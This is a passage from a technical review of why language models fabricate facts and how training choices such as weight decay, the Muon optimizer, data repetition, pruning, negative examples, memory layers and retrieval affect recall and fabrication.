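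In a version trained for longer, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 also improved performance on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning, even though it increased the loss on new text from 2.61 to 2.71. That increase lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 9%. A developer might reasonably choose stronger decay for the gains in reasoning, but these tests don't measure factual recall or fabrication.

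Results from image networks thus support the prediction that weight decay makes models lose rare facts. These pretraining experiments did not test whether it also reduces false associations, as predicted, and in fine-tuning weight decay had almost no effect.

### Merging the value and output matrices

The one-layer theory behind "Raul codes in Java" suggests a more drastic change, replacing the separately trained value and output matrices with a single matrix. This would stop associations from spreading to people the model has no evidence about, but it would also stop the model from inferring that Raul speaks French.

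There is reason to doubt that it would work in a large model. Han and colleagues found that the product of the two matrices stays close to full rank at the default weight decay and even at ten times that strength. There could still be a mild preference for low rank, but it is evidently too weak to leave only a few patterns.

The associative memory that Kaplan and colleagues describe is also a single matrix, yet the association with Greece still spreads from Bergadena to Milan because the two names have overlapping representations. The one-layer theory excludes this kind of spread by assuming that all words are equally distant from one another. Merging the matrices would therefore remove at most one of the ways associations spread.

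Using the merged matrix instead of the two factors would also raise the number of parameters per head from about 1 million to about 17 million in a model with a width of 4,096 and attention heads of size 128. The direct evidence for this remedy still comes from the one-layer simulation, so its effect on fabrication in full-size models is unknown.

### Muon and rare facts

The choice of optimizer affects how quickly a model learns rare facts. In a simple associative memory, a fact that appears 16 times as often as another contributes a gradient 16 times as large. The Muon optimizer keeps the gradient matrix's singular vectors but makes all its singular values equal, so the memory learns frequent and rare facts at the same rate.

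Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, analysed this for a one-layer memory in which all facts have perpendicular representations. Suppose there are 10,000 facts, a fifth of which account for 80% of the training examples. If a single step of gradient descent is large enough to give the frequent facts a probability of 90%, the rare ones reach only about 0.02%, twice the probability of a blind guess. Muon brings both groups to about 90%. Adam can match Muon or fall far behind, depending on how the coordinates of the representations overlap. The rare facts catch up with further steps of gradient descent, because the frequent ones stop producing large gradients once the model has learned them.

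They then trained a 160-million-parameter language model on questions about more than 200,000 fictitious people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Muon, Adam and gradient descent with momentum all did well on the people who appeared most often. On the rarest people, Adam beat gradient descent and Muon clearly beat Adam. Most of Muon's advantage came from using it on the value and output matrices and the feed-forward layers, where models are thought to store facts.

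This supports the prediction about accuracy, at least for how fast a model learns rare facts. But only the first token of each answer had to be right, so a model could name the correct month of birth, invent the day, and still be marked correct. The questions also covered only people in the training data.

Muon spreads the strength of a model's weights more evenly over many directions, which is the opposite of a low-rank preference. If low rank is what spreads associations, the theory also predicts that a model trained with Muon should give less definite answers about people it never saw in training. The experiment changed only the optimizer, so asking the same models about such people and recording their wrong answers would test this directly.

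### Pressure to memorize

If models fabricate because they fall back on shared patterns, one remedy is to make them store more individual items. Under the interpolation account, this should reduce errors about facts in the training data but not errors about facts absent from it.

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, built a training loss that controls this pressure with one setting, $\alpha$:

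$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{standard}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sharp}}$$

The sharp loss is ordinary cross-entropy after multiplying all the model's scores by 10. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the correct one scores 0.5 lower than the other. The standard loss is about 0.97 and the sharp loss about 5.0. If the correct token scores 0.5 higher instead, the sharp loss is only 0.007. Training with the sharp loss therefore mostly raises the scores of correct tokens that the model doesn't yet rank first.

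They trained models with 82 million to 27 billion parameters on text that included 50 questions from each of five benchmarks, and held out another 950 from each. Accuracy on the included questions rose with $\alpha$ for every model and benchmark, and generally rose faster in larger models. Accuracy on the held-out questions barely changed. In GPT-2 Small, for example, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.6 increased accuracy on included science questions from 63.5% to 73.2%, and on held-out ones from 63.2% to 64.8%. The models also became better at predicting text that occurred only once in training.

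Only one of Zhang and Emami's tests measures something close to fabrication. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers from GPT-2 Small rose from 32.4% to 41.7%. They attribute this to better recall of facts in the training data. The result is promising, but it comes from a small, old model and training runs of only 449 steps. Misconceptions are also different from gaps in knowledge, so the result is only weak evidence about invented citations.

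The same pressure could make fabrications harder to detect. The average overlap among ten sampled continuations of the same prompt rose from 0.37 to 0.53 as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1. If the overlap also rises for unfamiliar questions, a model might give the same invented birthday every time, and repeated sampling would no longer reveal that it was a guess.

### Larger and smaller models

Under the interpolation account, a larger model has more room for private features, so it can store exceptions without disturbing shared patterns. It should therefore recall more rare facts, but it should still answer questions about unfamiliar people because the shared patterns remain.

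Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, derived the first prediction for a model that learns several tasks at once but has room for only $N$ features. The best such model keeps the features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance to that task. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and the features of each have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's most important feature has a utility of only 0.05. A model with room for four features therefore learns nothing about the rare task, however long it trains.

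Size also affects what a model retains between examples. In a small model, updates from common tasks overwrite what the model learned from one example of a rare task before the next one arrives. A large model soon handles the common tasks well, so they produce only weak updates, and what it learns about the rare task can accumulate over many examples.

They confirmed this by pretraining OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters and mixing two artificial tasks into the text at controlled rates. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. For the same total number of examples, loss was higher with a hundred examples every hundred batches than with one in every batch. In a 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often happened to point along or against the direction that the task needed, while in the 1-billion-parameter model they were almost perpendicular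 to it.

These tasks, comparison and modular addition, follow rules that the models could learn from half of the possible examples and apply to the rest. A person's birthday can't be inferred from other people's birthdays. The mechanism should still apply to arbitrary facts, because the updates that store them can also be overwritten, but the experiment measured loss and accuracy on the tasks, not false statements about people.

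Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, found a drawback to size in much smaller models. They trained models on single-digit addition and subtraction, leaving out the four problems that combine 5 and 7. They also trained them on the capitals of 50 places, and then on both subjects together.

| Parameters | Left-out sums, arithmetic only | Capitals, facts only | Left-out sums, both | Capitals, both |
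|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 2,000 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% | 0 of 40 | 2.0% |
| about 6,000 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 87.6% |
| about 20,000 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| about 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |

The smallest model worked out the missing sums but couldn't store the capitals, and the larger ones did the reverse. After training on both subjects, no model got a missing sum right. The smallest model is the only one in which learning facts displaced a rule, because the larger models had already failed on the missing sums without any facts to learn. This limits the support for Barron and White's conclusion that learning facts and learning rules compete. The smallest model's rule was also narrow. When the numbers went up to 19, the model got none of the additions right and fewer than 5% of the subtractions.

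The result counts against a simple version of premise 2. Training with spare capacity produced fits that memorized the sums and gave wrong answers where a simple rule would have given right ones. It is weaker evidence about large language models, which train on far more varied data than a few hundred sums. In the OLMo experiments, the larger models were the ones that learned the rules.

The best evidence on how model size affects fabrication still comes from citations, where larger models recall more obscure papers. This evidence supports the prediction about recall well, but a larger model can still invent an answer when it doesn't recall one. Extending the fitted recall curve far beyond its data suggests that reliable references on the rarest topics would take tens of trillions of parameters. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that adding more examples of a rare task to the training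 data may be more efficient than enlarging the model.

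## Data selection and separate memory as remedies

Developers can also change a model's training data. Under the statistical account, errors come from facts that appear in that data once or never, so a remedy is to show the model more facts, or the same facts more often. Under the storage account, a remedy is to give the model fewer facts to store, or to keep facts outside its ordinary weights.

### Repeating facts

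Copying documents is an easy way to show facts more often, but it doesn't address the cause of the statistical bound. Suppose again that 20 million of 100 million statements about birthdays are singletons. If a developer copies every document, no birthday appears only once, but the people who were missing from the corpus are still missing. The singleton rate matters because it estimates the share of facts that are missing, so singletons have to be counted before copying, as in Uzunoglu and colleagues' runs with repeated data. Only new documents about people missing from the corpus would lower that share.

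Copies may still help a model store facts that the corpus contains, though it can take many of them. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), which compares number formats for pretraining, found that models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer in natural text. They came to recall facts at between about 10 and 100 appearances. On synthetic data, training with 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers roughly halved the typical probability of the right answer for facts seen one to four times, but lowered it by at most 7% for facts seen 32 times or more. A singleton copied once would therefore no longer count as a singleton, but the model probably still couldn't recall it.

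Repetition also weakens calibration, and under the statistical bound, a badly calibrated model can make fewer errors. To reduce errors this way, Miao and Kearns trained T5-Small, a small language model, on invented biographies with a singleton rate of about 28%, then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each in the last third of training. The share of false biographies fell by about 40%. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8 to 10%, and repetition at both stages had almost no effect. At the setting they found most robust for T5-Small, hallucination fell by up to 38%, while miscalibration rose by up to 17% and training took 1.5 times as much compute.

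These hallucination rates come from biographies that the models generated without being prompted about a particular person. A model can improve on this measure just by writing more often about people on whom it makes fewer errors. Its share of false statements could fall from 27% to 16% this way without the model learning any new facts. Miao and Kearns also measured errors on prompts about named people. After the late repetition, T5-Small's error rate on these prompts dipped slightly and then levelled off at about its earlier value, whereas it kept falling in ordinary training. These results are weak evidence that repetition would help someone who asks about a particular economist.

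Repetition can have side effects too. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may drift towards the repeated facts, and *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) found such a drift. The researchers continued training language models on text about pairs of candidates, varying only how often each candidate appeared with certain keywords. The models had almost no preference when exposure was equal, but shifted towards the candidate that had appeared more often with the keyword when it was unequal. This shift was about ten times as strong in a Ministral model as in a Llama model. In Uzunoglu and colleagues' chemistry experiments, extra passes through the data helped when singletons were few, but a single pass worked best when they were common.

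### Leaving facts out

If storage is the limit, leaving out some facts should improve recall of the rest. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, showed that when the training facts contain more information than a model can hold, its accuracy falls below what its capacity would allow. The shortfall grows when some facts appear much more often than others. Their remedy uses the training loss to drop facts that the model can't learn and to emphasize rarer ones that it can.

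Data selection raised accuracy to the capacity limit on partly synthetic data. Ye and colleagues then pretrained a GPT-2 model with 110 million parameters on a selection of Wikipedia text. The model memorized 1.3 times as many facts about entities as it did with standard training, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full dataset.

Wang and colleagues' experiments with small adapters on Qwen3-8B suggest the same conclusion. Their error rates, corrected for the answers the model would have got right by guessing, give a rough count of the facts it knew.

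| Facts taught | Known, rank 4 | Known, rank 16 | Known, rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 480 | 490 | 500 |
| 2,048 | 1,780 | 1,940 | 1,980 |
| 8,192 | 1,780 | 4,720 | 7,240 |
| 28,672 | 510 | 1,210 | 5,990 |

At every rank, the model recalled fewer facts after training on 28,672 of them than after training on 8,192. Limited memory alone can't explain this because, as Wang and colleagues point out, an ideal learner could ignore the surplus facts and lose nothing. The losses must come partly from how training uses the available memory, and longer training might have reduced them.

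Good evidence shows that pruning improves recall, at least for small models. Whether it would help a model with hundreds of billions of parameters depends on whether the facts in its data exceed its capacity, which is much less certain. Pruning also doesn't stop the model from answering questions about the dropped facts. If standard training leaves a model able to recall 300 of 1,000 facts, a 1.3-fold improvement brings that to 390, and the model can still fabricate answers about the other 610. By the statistical account, pruning should add errors, since each dropped fact becomes one the model has never seen. In practice, dropping facts does little harm if the model couldn't have learned them anyway.

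### Changing the mixture

Developers can also keep all the facts and change how much other text the training data contains. A model with limited capacity minimizes its loss by using each bit where it reduces the loss most. For random facts, the gain per bit stays constant until the model has stored them all, while for ordinary text it shrinks as the model learns the most useful patterns.

Suppose a bit spent on facts lowers the loss on facts by 1 unit, and the next bit spent on other text lowers the loss on that text by 0.05. If facts make up a share $r$ of the data, they deserve memory only when

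$$r \times 1 > (1-r)\times 0.05$$

which means when $r$ is above about 4.8%. At 4% the best allocation stores no facts at all, and at 6% it starts storing them. A larger model has already learned more of the patterns in ordinary text, so its next bit there may gain only 0.01, and the threshold drops to 1%. The same mixture can thus teach facts to a large model and none to a small one. Xu and colleagues cite work that found abrupt transitions of this kind when researchers mixed random facts with structurally complex data.

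Xu and colleagues made gentler changes to the data mixture in their own experiment. They trained transformers with 0.66 million to 18.4 million parameters on about 25,000 arbitrary facts, adding enough rule-derived facts to make up between 25% and 95% of the training set. Small and medium-sized models generally accepted the fewest false facts at intermediate mixtures, while larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. All the arbitrary facts stayed in the data, so the differences came from the rule-derived facts added to them. This supports the storage account's prediction that the mixture matters most when capacity is limited. It is weaker evidence about fabrication, because the models scored candidate facts and did not answer questions in words.

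### Training against false answers

Guo and Li instead advise developers to emphasize rejecting false claims. They base this on their theorem on limited storage and on experiments with random strings, in which putting more weight on facts during training made the models accept more false strings and store less information per fact.

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, tried something close to this on base models. They asked each model factual questions, collected the wrong answers that it most often considered probable, and paired five of these with each correct answer. Training then minimized

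$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(o^+)}{\pi_0(o^+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(o^-)}{\pi_0(o^-)}\right) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

$o^+$ is the correct answer and $o^-$ is a wrong one. $\pi_0$ is the model's probability before this training, $\pi$ is its probability now, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of the two terms. The first term rewards a wider gap between the correct answer and the wrong one, and the second is the ordinary loss on text that states the fact. The table gives accuracy on two sets of questions.

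| Training | Qwen3-4B, PopQA | Qwen3-4B, Wikidata | Llama 3 8B, PopQA | Llama 3 8B, Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 20.7% | 23.7% | 27.6% |
| First term only | 9.7% | 33.8% | 15.7% | 54.4% |
| Second term only | 30.0% | 37.4% | 13.4% | 53.2% |
| Both | 37.7% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 64.7% |

On PopQA, widening the gap alone made both models worse. The first term depends only on ratios, so training can satisfy it by making the wrong answer less probable without making the right one more probable. If the wrong answer falls from 40% to 4%, the freed probability may go to other wrong answers. For a stranger's birthday, ruling out five dates would improve the odds of a blind guess only from one in 365 to one in 360.

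Using both terms gave the best accuracy in every column. Liu and colleagues seem to have trained and tested on the same PopQA questions, so these figures measure how well the models memorized the answers, not how they would respond to questions outside the training data. Qwen3-4B still failed on 62% of the PopQA questions, and its score on a reasoning benchmark fell from 71.8% to 66.1%. The odd drop in Llama's PopQA accuracy after training on plain facts suggests that this baseline was poorly tuned. Negative examples appear to help models learn specific facts, but it is unclear whether they reduce fabrication.

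Liu and colleagues argue that if a corpus mentions brand A's red shoes 1,000 times as often as brand B's blue ones, a model may link "shoes are" with "red" and neglect the brand. Training worked better with wrong answers that the model itself favoured than with wrong answers chosen because they were common in the dataset. This is consistent with premise 3, that the fit gives unfamiliar cases an answer of the right kind, although any learner that relies on frequent patterns would make the same mistake.

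### What exact fitting would predict

Several of these results are surprising if premise 1 of the interpolation account is taken literally. In linear regression, a second copy of a training example only repeats an equation, so the exact fits stay the same, including the one with the smallest weights. Repetition could then change how fast training reaches that fit, but not the fit itself. Pruning would also be pointless, because a model that fits all its data exactly already recalls every fact in it. A model that gives each correct answer a probability near 1 would also have almost nothing left to learn from negative examples.

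The results are less surprising if training stops short of an exact fit. In the example with 100 economists, the model had learned less than 5% of each person's individual difference by the time the shared weight had nearly settled. If one economist had appeared ten times instead of once, the model would have learned nearly 40% of her difference by then. The shared weight would still determine the answer about someone absent from the training data. The effects of repetition and pruning are therefore evidence against exact fitting in these experiments, but training may still favour simple solutions along the way.

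### Lookup tables inside the network

Some designs give a model a separate place for facts. A memory layer contains a large table of entries, each with a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, both lists of numbers that gradient descent adjusts. For each token, the layer computes a query $q$ from the network's current activity, finds the small set $I$ of keys that match it best, and outputs a weighted average of their values:

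$$y = \sum_{i \in I} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_{j \in I} e^{q \cdot k_j}}$$

With a million entries of 1,024 numbers each, the values alone add about a billion parameters, but a token that uses 32 entries involves only about 33,000 of them. The layer can also find the best matches quickly. If each key combines one of 1,000 first halves with one of 1,000 second halves, searching a million keys takes about 2,000 half-key comparisons.

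Other designs calculate an entry's address directly from the last few tokens, without a comparison step, much as a Bloom filter calculates positions from an item's text. A given economist's name therefore always leads to the same entry.

On the storage account, such tables should improve recall because they add capacity with little extra computation. If each value held 2 bits, as parameters in ordinary transformers can, a billion values could store the details of about 40 million fictitious people. Tables should also reduce interference between facts. Learning that the invented town of Bergadena is in Greece would change the answer for Milan only to the extent that the two names share entries, though similar names may well share them.

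The interpolation account also predicts that a memory table should improve recall of stored facts without reducing fabrication about people absent from the training data. No training example adjusts an entry that only an absent person's name would look up, so the entry holds no information about that person, like the untrained private feature of a new economist. The rest of the network still produces a typical answer. To test this prediction, researchers would have to count false answers about people outside the data separately from accuracy on people inside it.

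A more radical design trains the model to fetch facts instead of storing them. Developers insert a database request into the training text wherever a fact occurs, and leave the fact's tokens out of the loss. Training then doesn't directly reward storing the fact in the weights. When the model later writes a request, the software runs it and inserts the result. If the database has no entry, the empty result gives the model an explicit sign that it lacks the fact. According to premise 5, ordinary weights provide no such sign. The model could still ignore the empty result and guess, so it also needs training that rewards abstention.

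### Search and the errors that remain

Chatbots with web search use a simpler method, retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches for relevant documents and adds passages from them to the prompt, and the model answers from those passages. Guo and Li note that memory is then no longer the limiting factor. A model with the right page in its prompt only has to copy the title, so a paper that appears once on the web can be as easy to copy as one that appears 10,000 times.

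This benefit is only weak evidence about why models fabricate without search, since retrieval would help whether the weights lack a fact because of limited storage, too few repetitions or a preference for shared patterns.

Search can still return the wrong source. A query about an economist's work on loan repayment may bring up a paper by someone with the same surname, and the model may credit it to her. If she never wrote such a paper, the search should return nothing. But a search engine will usually return something similar anyway, and the model then has to reject it as irrelevant.

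The model may also misread a correct source. Wang and colleagues suggest that a long prompt creates a storage problem because the model must divide limited attention among many facts. They apply their formula for lossy storage to the prompt, where $B$ is now the information about the facts that the model can effectively use. If $B$ is again 160 bits and each fact has ten possible answers, the model would get at least 27% wrong with 100 facts in the prompt, and at least 48% with 200. This is an analogy, and the real limit would depend on the model and the text. But they cite evaluations in which models had more trouble finding information as prompts grew longer, or when the question and the source used different words.

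Finally, a model may cite a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't make. Suppose the economist's actual paper finds that group lending had no clear effect on repayment, and the model cites it as evidence that group lending improves repayment. The title, co-authors, journal and year are all correct, so audits that look for nonexistent papers, like Zhao and colleagues' check of 111 million references, would count the reference as valid. If search replaces invented papers with misused real ones, such audits will overstate the improvement. Finding these errors requires comparing each claim with the text of the cited paper.
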